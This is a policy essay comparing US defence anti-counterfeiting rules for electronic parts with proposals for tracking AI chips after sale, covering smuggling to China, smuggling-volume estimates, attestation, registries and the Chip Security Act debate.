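# Cooperative Buyers and Adversarial Holders: What Anti-Counterfeiting Can Teach AI Chip Tracking

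## What anti-counterfeiting does, and what AI chip tracking asks for

Anti-counterfeiting rules for electronics set out what a purchaser must do to keep fake, worn-out or falsely labelled components out of its equipment. The US Department of Defense (DoD) writes such rules into its contracts, which require contractors to buy from known sources, record where each part came from, test parts they cannot trace and report suspect parts. Proponents of AI chip tracking, a newer idea, want a record of who holds the processors that train and run large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and a way to check where those processors are after the manufacturer has sold them.

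Anti-counterfeiting and AI chip tracking both require an inspector, who may be a regulator, a manufacturer's auditor or a treaty body, to establish that an object is what, and where, somebody claims it is. Electronics purchasers have had written standards for checking that parts are genuine since 2009, and designers of a chip-tracking scheme can look there for methods. How much they can borrow depends on whether the person who has the part cooperates. Anti-counterfeiting rules rely on a purchaser who wants a genuine part. A tracking scheme may have to deal with a holder (whoever has physical possession of a chip after sale, lawfully or not) who has a genuine chip and wants to hide its location.

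### What counts as a counterfeit

A part is counterfeit if someone misrepresents its maker, model, grade, age or condition. For US defence contractors, the legal definition comes from *252.246-7007 Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), one of two contract clauses on counterfeit parts in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the general federal purchasing rules. Clause 7007 covers any "unlawful or unauthorized reproduction, substitution, or alteration" that someone has knowingly passed off as an authentic, unmodified part from the original manufacturer or a source the manufacturer has authorised. This includes used parts sold as new and parts with a false grade, serial number, lot number, date code or performance figure.

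The clause also defines a part as "suspect counterfeit" once credible evidence, which can be as simple as a look at the package, gives reasonable doubt that it is authentic. The duties to quarantine and report the part begin at that point, without proof of fraud.

Counterfeits come in several kinds:

- A recycled part is one that someone has pulled out of scrapped equipment and sold as new.
- A remarked part carries new lettering that claims a different maker, a higher grade or a later date.
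- An out-of-specification part failed the manufacturer's tests and reached the market anyway as a good one.
- An overproduced part comes from a contract factory that made more units than the owner of the design ordered and sold the surplus on the side.
- A cloned part is a copy that another firm built without permission.

Only the clone is necessarily a copy. In the other cases, the silicon may have come from the right production line, but its history or quality is misrepresented. Trademark law takes a similar approach. Campbell explains in *Debugging the Trademark Laws* (2023) that reselling a used, refurbished or remarked part under its genuine trademark infringes the mark if the seller does not disclose the part's altered state to the purchaser.

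### One microcircuit, from factory to contractor

On 30 June 2020, First Lieutenant David Schmitz of the US Air Force died when the ejection seat of his F-16 threw him clear of the aircraft and the parachutes failed to deploy. According to Campbell, the Air Force Research Laboratory later examined the seat's recovery sequencer, which triggers the parachutes, and found at least ten suspect parts, including four flash memory chips. That finding does not by itself establish that the suspect parts caused the failure, but it shows that suspect chips can end up in equipment a pilot's life depends on.

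The chip starts in a fabrication plant. According to Campbell, making it typically takes about twelve weeks and can involve as many as 1,400 steps. Machines build the circuitry in layers on a silicon wafer, cut the wafer into individual dies, then package and test each one. Finally, the manufacturer marks the top of the package with its logo, the part number, the performance grade and production codes. These marks are the first safeguard, because anyone who handles the chip later can read what it is supposed to be and compare the codes with the paperwork. On their own they are weak evidence, since a counterfeiter can sand off the marks and print new ones.

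The chip goes from the plant to an authorised distributor, a firm with the manufacturer's written permission to sell its parts. These distributors must generally get their stock only from original manufacturers, and auditors check that they store and handle it properly. Brokers and independent distributors get their chips from other places, and many in the industry regard these sellers as a main source of counterfeits. Buying from authorised sources works by keeping counterfeiters out of the supply chain.

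The second DFARS clause, *252.246-7008 Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), sets an order of preference for suppliers. If our chip is in production, or in stock in the authorised channel, the contractor must buy it from the original manufacturer, an authorised supplier, or a supplier that deals exclusively in parts from those two. Military aircraft often stay in service after their chips go out of production, so the part may be neither in production nor in stock. The contractor can then buy from a supplier it has vetted itself, provided it uses established counterfeit-prevention standards to vet the supplier, takes responsibility for the authenticity of the parts, and accepts government review and audit of its choice.

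If those sources fail as well, the contractor may buy elsewhere, but it has more to do because less is known about the part's past. It must promptly notify the government's contracting officer in writing. It must also inspect, test and authenticate the part, and keep the documentation for the government to see. The same duties apply if a subcontractor refuses to accept the clause, or if the contractor cannot confirm that a part is new and has not been mixed with used or returned ones.

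The next safeguard is traceability, an unbroken record of who has held a part since it left its manufacturer, kept in documents such as purchase orders, packing slips and certificates of conformance. Under clause 7008, a contractor that is neither the chip's manufacturer nor an authorised supplier needs a process for tracking the chip from the original manufacturer until the government accepts the finished product. The contractor may fit the effort to the consequences of a failure. If the record has a gap, the contractor can still use the chip but is responsible for testing it.

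Inspecting chips on arrival catches the cruder fakes, such as those with lettering that doesn't match the manufacturer's, a date code that disagrees with the packing slip, or traces of old solder on the legs. A laboratory can also X-ray a chip or open its package to check whether the die inside matches the marking, and run an electrical test to check whether the chip performs to its grade.

How much testing is enough? Clause 7007 tells the contractor to weigh the probability of receiving a counterfeit, the probability that the chosen test will detect it, and the harm if a counterfeit gets installed. The clause gives no formula, but the three factors combine naturally. Write *p* for the chance that a part is counterfeit, *d* for the chance that the test catches a counterfeit, and *L* for the loss if one gets through. The expected loss per part is then

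*p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*.

Suppose 2% of a broker's chips are fake (*p*) and the test catches 90% of fakes (*d*). Two chips in every thousand will then be undetected fakes. That rate may be tolerable for a reading light but probably not for an ejection seat. The contractor can lower *p* by changing supplier or raise *d* by paying for a better test.

The last safeguard protects others who might buy from the same batch. Once the contractor has reason to suspect that the chip is counterfeit, it must tell the contracting officer and file a report with the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), through which government and contractors share such warnings. It must also keep the chip, because Clause 7007 forbids returning a suspect part to the seller or the supply chain until someone has determined that it is authentic. This prevents the seller from offering it to another customer. Contractors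 must screen GIDEP reports before they buy, so a report from one firm can save other firms money. In the Federal Register (2019), the government justified its wider reporting rule partly on the grounds that shared reports lower the risk of counterfeits entering the supply chain.

That rule also applies outside defence. Under *46.317 Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2026), contracting officers at any agency include a reporting clause in contracts for items subject to higher-level quality standards, and for critical items where they judge it appropriate. Because a firm might hesitate to accuse a supplier in a shared database, the reporting clause, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects a contractor from civil liability for reporting a suspect electronic part if it made a reasonable effort to check the facts.

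### The standards behind the clauses, and who must follow them

Neither DFARS clause lists tests or names a standard. Both refer to recognised government or industry practice, and clause 7008 also refers to the standards DoD has adopted. The best known of these is AS5553, from SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and vehicle industries. SAE released it in April 2009 and DoD adopted it four months later, according to ERAI's *Newly Revised Counterfeit Avoidance Standard SAE AS5553 B along with SAE ARP6328*. The general federal rules do name AS5553. The revised Part 46 on quality assurance, published under the heading *FAR Overhaul*, gives it as an example of a higher-level quality standard that a contract for complex or critical items may require.

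AS5553 is a management standard. An earlier revision, SAE International's *AS5553A Fraudulent/Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2013), listed practices that parallel the journey above: keep authentic parts available, buy from reliable sources, assure authenticity, control suspect parts, and report them to other potential users and to the authorities. The current revision, E, is SAE International's *Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (November 2025). It is addressed to buyers, meaning organisations that procure parts and integrate them into products. Laboratory testing falls under a companion document, AS6171, which SAE International's *SAE AS5553B* lists as a related standard for test methods on suspect parts.

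Government reviewers look at all this when they examine how a contractor buys, and DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 44* includes the counterfeit-detection system among the things to review. DoD officials decide whether a review is needed once they expect the contractor's sales to the government to exceed $50 million over the next twelve months. If the contractor lacks an acceptable detection system, the government may disapprove its purchasing system and withhold payments. It can also refuse to reimburse the contractor for counterfeit parts and rework.

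Clause 7007 binds a prime contractor only if the firm falls under the federal Cost Accounting Standards, a set of bookkeeping rules for government contractors. When that contractor passes the clause on to its subcontractors, it must leave out the sentence containing this limit, so a small supplier further down the chain can have duties that it would not have as a prime contractor. Clause 7008 has no such threshold. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) keeps both clauses in force as described here, with their January 2023 wording. The memorandum took effect on 1 February 2026 as part of a drive to cut procurement rules that neither statute nor sound purchasing requires.

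### AI chips after the sale

The concern with AI chips is mostly that genuine products will end up in the wrong hands. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce imposed broad restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened them a year later, extending the licence requirement to dozens of other countries it suspected of passing chips on. By the end of 2024 it had widened the restrictions again.

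*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how enforcement worked at the time. Exporters checked buyers against the Entity List, a blacklist maintained by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A buyer willing to break the law could set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators could need years to expose it and add it to the list. Once the chips had left the country, neither the exporter nor Commerce had a reliable way of knowing who possessed them.

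Diversion is moving a genuine chip to a place or user for which it was not authorised. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. He put them in a data centre in Malaysia to satisfy inspectors, then sent them on to China. Because the chips were genuine, no test of the silicon would have found anything wrong with them.

A defence contractor's traceability record can stop when the government accepts the product. The troublesome part of an AI chip's history starts at about that point, and tracking proposals aim to extend the record past it.

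One element is a chip registry, a record of each chip's identity, owner and declared location that the parties update at every transfer. Like a register of vehicles or land, it is only as accurate as what people report, unless somebody checks the reports.

Attestation checks a chip's identity from a distance. The manufacturer stores in each chip a secret key that outsiders should not be able to read. The inspector sends the chip a new random message, and the chip uses its key to sign that message together with details of its configuration. The inspector then verifies the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature means that whatever answered has access to that chip's key. It does not reveal where the answer came from, so proposals for location verification also time the reply to a server at a known place. CNAS notes that Google already uses a remote hardware check to confirm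 that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, but Google runs those data centres itself.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a less friendly setting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They ask how governments could check each other's compliance with a treaty, and they assume that a cheater may be a well-resourced state. Their general approach is to locate the chips once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the fabrication plants, and then keep them under observation.

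Observation could mean sending inspectors to data centres to count chips and install cameras. This could begin immediately but requires physical access. Alternatively, the chip itself, or a second processor added alongside it, could attest to the chip's location. This would spare the host country the visits and might reveal only the chip's general location, but it probably needs better chip security than exists today, since anyone who extracted the attestation key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to find, while the AI chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

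### The two problems side by side

CNAS writes about smuggling, and Scher and Thiergart write about treaties. The comparison with counterfeit parts is an inference from their work. In the table, a check fails when a counterfeit passes as genuine or a diverted chip passes as being at its recorded location.

| | Counterfeit part | Diverted AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| What is false | The part: its maker, model, grade, age or condition | The account of where the chip is or who has it; the chip itself is genuine |
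| Who is deceived | The purchaser, and through it the government customer | The inspector, and often the exporter; the holder knows the truth |
| Who holds the object during the check | The purchaser, or a laboratory working for it | The holder, who is also the party under suspicion |
| Who loses if the check fails | The purchaser, which may bear the cost of replacement and rework, and whoever relies on the equipment | The government or treaty partners that wanted the chip kept elsewhere |
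| Who gains if the check succeeds | The purchaser, which can reject the part, and other buyers whom its report warns | The inspector and those it acts for; the evading holder may lose the chip, future supply or its liberty |

Anti-counterfeiting and AI chip tracking both have to deal with an adversary. A dishonest seller of counterfeit parts has usually handed the part over before it is checked. He can prepare it as cleverly as he likes beforehand, but he cannot stop the buyer from cutting it open. A holder who has diverted a chip, by contrast, still has it when the inspector asks about it, and can decide whether to answer, what to show, and what to do to the hardware in the meantime.

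In the earlier notation, the purchaser bears at least part of the expected loss *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, so it benefits whenever *d*, the chance of detection, goes up, and it has a reason to pay for that (though purchasers do not always check or report as the rules expect). A holder who has diverted a chip also has the object in hand, but it loses *H* if caught, so its expected loss is *d* × *H* and it benefits whenever *d* goes down.

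This reversal applies only to holders with something to hide. A cloud company whose chips are all where it declared them has no reason to lower *d*, and may welcome a check that clears it. The inspector does not know in advance which kind of holder it is inspecting.

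## The view that the precedent fails when the holder wants to evade

An anti-counterfeiting regime relies on a willing purchaser to present the part for inspection, test it honestly and report a bad result. A holder who has diverted a chip does none of these things. On this view, the remaining standards, forms and laboratory methods are of little use, because they all depend on someone who has the object and wants to know the truth about it. The comparison with counterfeit parts is an inference from work on chip security and smuggling.

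### What the unwilling holder withdraws

A contractor that doubts a flash memory chip sends it to the laboratory, but a holder whose chips have gone abroad has none to send, and has to produce something only when an inspector asks. A holder that does present chips may move them after the inspection. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that in the Malaysian case described earlier, a broker rented the data-centre space specifically to fool any Nvidia staff who came to inspect, and the chips were gone some weeks later.

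A holder who wants to evade can also make an inspection produce a false result, even when the inspector follows the procedure correctly. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to a House committee, cites reporting that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. US prosecutors similarly allege that people diverting servers made by Supermicro, a US manufacturer, showed inspectors dummy servers.

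A buyer who reports a fake is the victim of a fraud, but a diverter who reported a diverted chip would be confessing to an offence. The people around the diverter may also be reluctant to report. Grunewald and Fist point out that a US exporter faces criminal penalties only for wilful violations, which gives firms a reason to know as little as possible about where their chips end up. Nvidia requires inspections for its high-end servers, but GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that the inspectors are often local salespeople at Nvidia and Supermicro, who have an incentive to sell.

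Chip smuggling is easier to uncover when whoever holds the chips wants to help. Grunewald and Fist note that outside researchers uncovered smuggling to Russia on a large scale because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military hardware and the researchers could trace the chips inside. Like a defence contractor with a counterfeit part, the soldiers had the hardware and wanted the truth known. Nobody in China is in that position. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly restrict investigations by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces US export controls.

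### The incentives in numbers

A small model shows why better tests affect purchasers and evaders differently. All the figures in it are illustrative.

A purchaser gains by testing a part when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* and *L* are the chance of a fake and the loss from one, as before, and *c* is the cost of the test. Take *p* = 2%, *L* = $50,000 and *c* = $200. An untested part carries an expected loss of $1,000, so the test is well worth buying. (This assumes a test that catches every fake. One that catches 90% would still save $900.)

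If the purchaser has a cleaner supplier, with only 0.2% fakes, the expected loss falls to $100 and the purchaser skips the $200 test. If a laboratory then offers the same test for $50, the purchaser goes back to testing without being ordered to.

A holder gains by evading when

*G* > *q* × *F*.

Here *G* is the gain from evasion, *q* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty (called *H* earlier). The chance *q* covers more than a single inspection, since customs officers, informers and journalists can also expose a diverter.

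If a broker can sell 2,000 chips in China for $20,000 more apiece than he paid, *G* is $40 million. With *q* at 25% and *F* at $100 million, the expected penalty is $25 million, so he diverts the chips. He would do so even if the authorities also took back the profit whenever they caught him, because his expected gain would then be $30 million, still more than the expected penalty.

The $50 test does not change the broker's decision, because *c* does not appear in his inequality. Cheaper inspections might let the inspector visit more often, but that could raise *q* only if the visits reveal something, and the broker still has no reason to cooperate with them.

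He also has some control over *q*. Suppose the government doubles the penalty to $200 million. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $50 million and diversion no longer pays. But if the broker can cut the chance to 10%, for example by renting premises or using false labels, the expected penalty drops to $20 million. Diversion pays again as long as the concealment costs less than $20 million. The heavier penalty deters brokers who cannot hide well and gives the others a reason to spend more on hiding.

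### How large the gain is

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled AI chips. Grunewald and Fist published an estimate for 2024, and the most detailed one since is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch also reproduces a figure from the newsletter ChinaTalk. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a fourth estimate, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Some figures are in H100-equivalents, which express the computing power of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s.

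| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Press reports and market evidence, extrapolated with a probabilistic model |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Grunewald and Fist's figure, projected forward |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Indictments and press reports, scaled up for undetected cases, blended with a model of the Chinese resale market |
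| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years", as of November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts of hardware | None given | The firm's own model of chip production and destinations |

Epoch estimated its figure in two ways. On the export side, it listed alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, discounted them for false or overstated claims, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch combined the two estimates, with more weight on the export side because indictments give specific quantities.

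The agreement between the first three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's total and Epoch borrowed parts of their vendor model. SemiAnalysis used a separate method but has not published the number of chips behind its figure. Tom's Hardware converts that figure to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model.

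Customs data offer a more independent check because they do not depend on a guess about how many smugglers are never caught. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but the gap does not prove that smuggling occurred.

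Epoch's main estimate depends on such a guess. It assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The worked example takes its 25% for *q* from this assumption. That figure is probably too high as a measure of a smuggler's risk, because it includes cases that journalists exposed but no court has punished.

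These volumes are indirect evidence about *G*, because if several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally, the people who moved them presumably judged the gain to be worth the risk. Prices give a rough idea of the gain per chip. Epoch lists one case of about 2,000 chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million and a resale price of $103 million, and another of 4,800 chips with prices of $180 million and $230 million. Before the smuggler's costs, the margin was roughly $26,000 a chip in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

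But margins vary. Grunewald and Fist found that, in the cases reported by mid-2025, smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States. A year later, Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled within months.

The end user's gain differs from the broker's and may be larger. A Chinese AI developer wants the computing power, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that, as of mid-2025, the best banned chip had about seven times the training performance of the best chip the developer could legally import. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, describes Chinese buyers as "willing to pay almost any price" for AI servers.

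BIS had $55 million for all its export enforcement in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from just three reported smuggling cases were higher than that. They also think smugglers can probably spend more than fifteen times as much on smuggling as BIS can spend on enforcing the AI chip rules.

A penalty deters only to the extent that somebody can collect it. Grunewald and Fist say that several of the documented 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, which would be enough to deter the broker in the example if he expected to pay. But a shell company in Malaysia may have no assets by the time investigators identify it, and the buyer in China is largely out of reach.

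### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has long played down chip diversion. According to Infobae, the company told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the authorities and the media had found only "insignificant" diversion, tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. If that is right, evading holders are rare, and a tracking scheme would mostly deal with firms that have no wish to evade it. Nvidia has also argued that *G* is small. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the company said that Chinese buyers did not need to smuggle in Nvidia hardware because of progress at Huawei, the Chinese chip designer.

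Whether known diversion is insignificant depends on which cases count as known. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that C4ADS, a US non-profit that works from trade records, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. That amount would be insignificant. Epoch's list of public allegations, before any scaling up for undetected cases, comes to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Courts have not yet ruled on most of those allegations, and some of the chips may never have arrived. Even so, diversion on that scale is hard to call insignificant unless most of the allegations are wrong.

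Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since moved away from the company's earlier position. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence" of diversion and that a server system weighing nearly two tonnes would not fit in a backpack. On 1 December 2026 he told a House committee under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*. Two days later he was more direct with the Senate Banking Committee, though he did not say how many computers had been smuggled: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*).

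### Security built for cooperative owners

Some holders have a strong motive to evade, and controls built into the chip might make up for their lack of cooperation. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) favours such controls and says that many of the necessary features already exist in commercial products. But it warns that firms do not usually design those features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The features would need hardening before a government could rely on them to enforce export controls.

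Attestation and similar security features have a problem close to that of counterfeit testing. They mostly protect an owner who wants protection, such as a cloud company guarding its servers against intruders. In export enforcement, the owner may be the attacker, and he can open the package, as a counterfeit-testing laboratory would, to get at the security features inside.

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and argues that each calls for different defences. A smuggler who stages an inspection seems to belong in the covert category, since his scheme works only while nobody notices it. CNAS suggests tamper evidence as a promising next step. It makes physical interference visible afterwards without necessarily preventing it, and CNAS says this could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. That condition is a serious one for the view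 in this section, because somebody still has to get the holder to present the chip. Full tamper-proofing would reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report that grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They expect some actors to have a strong incentive to evade controls in the hardware, and they call robust anti-tamper techniques essential against attackers who may include states. They also think location verification could appeal to honest owners, who could use it to prove cheaply that they still have their chips. Like CNAS, they support the premise that technology built for cooperative owners is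 not enough, but they propose more engineering as the answer and do not conclude that tracking is hopeless.

Much has changed since the CNAS paper of January 2024 and the workshop that August. Smuggling now looks far more extensive. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024; their later estimate for that year was more than ten times that number. Software for locating chips has also advanced. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, says that working prototypes of location verification already run on Nvidia's H100. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling. The tool still relies on a willing holder, because it is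 a service for customers who want to monitor their own chips. Neither the prototypes nor Fleet Intelligence provides the physical hardening that CNAS called for.

### Cheating and cost

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to establish where export-controlled AI chips are. According to Infobae, the bill allows site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or a signal from the chip when it connects. By mid-November 2026, the Senate was considering whether to add the bill to the annual defence legislation.

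Soon after the bill was introduced, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist in Washington, made several objections to it in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. One is that holders will cheat by disabling location pings or routing them through proxy networks, which Hoefer argues is relatively easy. Another is that compliance will burden responsible US firms, which will have to pay for unproven systems and deal with false alarms, while smugglers carry on as before.

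These objections need different answers. The cost objection would apply even if every holder were honest, and making tracking free would not resolve the cheating objection. In the model, a tracking scheme's cost is a version of *c*, which falls on manufacturers and law-abiding holders, whereas cheating lowers *q*.

Much of the public argument concerns cost and feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Infobae reports that a research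 centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found the signal system to be the cheapest of the bill's options. This evidence weakens the cost objection but is of little help in judging whether a determined holder could defeat the signal.

The cost objection also has a commercial version. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that badly calibrated tracking could erode the trust that US dominance in semiconductors depends on. Foreign customers might buy elsewhere, including those who never meant to divert chips.

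CSIS separately notes that the draft of the bill it examined did not specify how to verify a chip's location if the trusted hardware were compromised, or what would happen to users who faked the signals. Hoefer does not test his claim about proxies. The claim is stronger against a chip that only reports an address than against the timed, signed replies described earlier, because a detour through a proxy adds delay and makes the chip look farther from the server than it is. A holder who had extracted the chip's key would not need the detour, which is why CNAS and O'Gara and colleagues emphasize physical security so strongly.

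Hoefer also objects that even a genuine location signal would not show who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore may be serving a US company's regional customers, or it may be part of a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. When he wrote, US controls mainly restricted where a chip went. The Straits Times reports that Washington has since moved to close the loophole that let Chinese firms use Nvidia chips remotely, which makes the user's identity matter more.

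Instead of tracking chips, Hoefer would vet customers more carefully, supervise resellers, monitor cloud infrastructure and work with allies to stop rerouting. Some of these measures can draw on evidence from people other than the holder, which helps if the holder is hiding something. Customer vetting is more exposed to this problem because it starts from what a buyer discloses about itself. In the Malaysian case, the broker helped his client set up a local shell company, with a website and an email address, to hide that the client was Chinese.

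## The view that most of the precedent still works

Much of the defence against counterfeit parts happens before anyone tests a part, through markings, authorised distribution and traceability records. A holder who wants to hide his AI chips can spoil an inspection of his own stock, but on this view he can do little about the rest of the system. Other firms recorded his chips before he had them, most other holders may have nothing to hide, and even the customer he smuggles for wants genuine chips. Proposals for chip registries are based on export law or arms control, so the link to counterfeit parts is again an inference.

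### Records made before the sale

Nvidia designs its AI chips, and a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes them. While the dies are still on the wafer, the foundry can write a permanent number into each one by blowing tiny fuses. This number, called an Electronic Chip ID, typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, under an industry standard from 2013. Anyone with access to the test pins on the circuit board can read it without opening the package.

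A production record built on these numbers would work as follows:

1. The foundry logs the ID of every die it makes.
2. The packaging firm logs the dies it receives, the ones it scraps, and the finished chip that each good die goes into.
3. The firms condense their logs into a short fingerprint and publish it.
4. When somebody later makes a claim about a chip, an inspector checks the claim against the log, and the log against the fingerprint.

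In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya argues that TSMC must already have such a log, because a foundry needs one to trace manufacturing faults. He infers this from industry practice, and TSMC has not confirmed it to him. He wants the company to publish the fingerprint now, before anyone has a strong motive to dispute its contents. He worries that an insider could edit the database to help smugglers. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about its newest manufacturing process. Cankaya reasons that people who can photograph such secrets might also be able to alter production records.

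The fingerprint is a cryptographic commitment, which ties the foundry to the contents of its log without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, *h*, which turns any piece of data into a short string. The same data always give the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data that give it too. Take four chips with the IDs A, B, C and D. The foundry hashes each ID, then hashes the results in pairs until one string is left (the plus sign means that one string follows another):

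- AB = *h*(*h*(A) + *h*(B))
- CD = *h*(*h*(C) + *h*(D))
- root = *h*(AB + CD)

This arrangement is called a Merkle tree, and the foundry publishes only the root.

Suppose customs officers later seize chip C, and an inspector wants to know whether it was in the log. The foundry gives him two strings, *h*(D) and AB. He hashes C himself, combines the result with *h*(D) to get CD, and combines that with AB. If he arrives at the published root, C was in the log when the foundry published it. For a log of a million chips he would need about twenty strings. (Chip IDs follow a pattern, so somebody with *h*(D) could work out D by trying likely values. The foundry can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each ID before hashing it.)

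If an employee has since deleted C, the remaining entries no longer produce the published root. According to Cankaya, the public log of website security certificates has used this method for more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

To count the chips, an inspector needs the whole log, which Cankaya suggests TSMC could show to people with security clearance. They would recompute the root from the full list and count the entries to get the number of chips on record. This check can show that nobody has changed the list since publication, but not that the list was complete to begin with. Cankaya considers secret production at that early stage far-fetched. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, would guard against it by monitoring the fabrication plants, for instance with continuous video of key machines. He counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could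 make sufficiently advanced chips.

A production record doesn't show where chips went, but without it an inspector would not know how many were missing. If the record lists a million chips and holders can account for 960,000, the other 40,000 could be in Shenzhen, in a warehouse or on a scrap heap.

### Sellers and transfers

Authorised distribution, the next safeguard in the counterfeit rules, also applies before an uncooperative holder has the chip. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US chip registration rule, found that Nvidia and AMD together had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. The government could therefore enforce registration at the point of manufacture by working with two or three companies.

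Registering later transfers is harder. Convergence Analysis notes that the United States makes American organisations report transfers of some defence goods, but has no precedent for making two foreign firms report a sale to each other. Requiring such reports would mean expanding the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad, and allies would probably object.

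Both sides also need to confirm a transfer record, since a seller could otherwise clear himself by reporting a sale that never happened. Cankaya cites Zhang and Guin (2019), in which each firm in the supply chain signs the chip's ID together with a record of the handover. This scheme is a cryptographic version of the traceability in the defence rules.

Authorised sellers have less reason to police AI chip sales than to police counterfeits. A distributor that passes on a counterfeit cheats its customer and may damage its own reputation, whereas one that sells genuine AI chips to a shell company receives the full price and gives its customer what it wanted. Sellers within the United States can also supply smugglers. Fortune (2025) reported in November that four people had been arrested over alleged chip smuggling. According to the indictment, one of them supplied the GPUs through his own electronics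 company in Alabama.

Defenders of the precedent can reply that registration records a buyer's name even when it does not stop the sale. Shavit proposes that if wafers or dies go missing after leaving the fabrication plant, the most recent holder should be responsible. If this rule also applied to finished chips, a distributor would have to either register the sale, which names the buyer, or answer for the chips itself. However, a shell company with no assets could sign for a shipment and then disappear. Holding the distributor responsible until somebody had verified the buyer would strengthen the rule, but it would also considerably burden firms that sell honestly.

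### Three designs for a registry

Shavit's registry is part of a larger scheme to verify what AI developers train on their chips. Once a chip reaches its final owner, a directory links its ID to that owner, who must report when the chip is resold or damaged. Inspectors then pick chips at random and ask to see them, on site or at a neutral location. They check the serial number to confirm that the owner has not secretly sold the chip, and they look for tampering.

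Shavit's scheme assumes that a cheat will break the rules only if he can still appear to comply. Such a holder presents the chip on request, because Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as auditors do when a company won't show its accounts. An owner who plans to abandon a shell company does not care whether it appears to comply. The scheme also needs the countries that make chips to let monitors into their plants.

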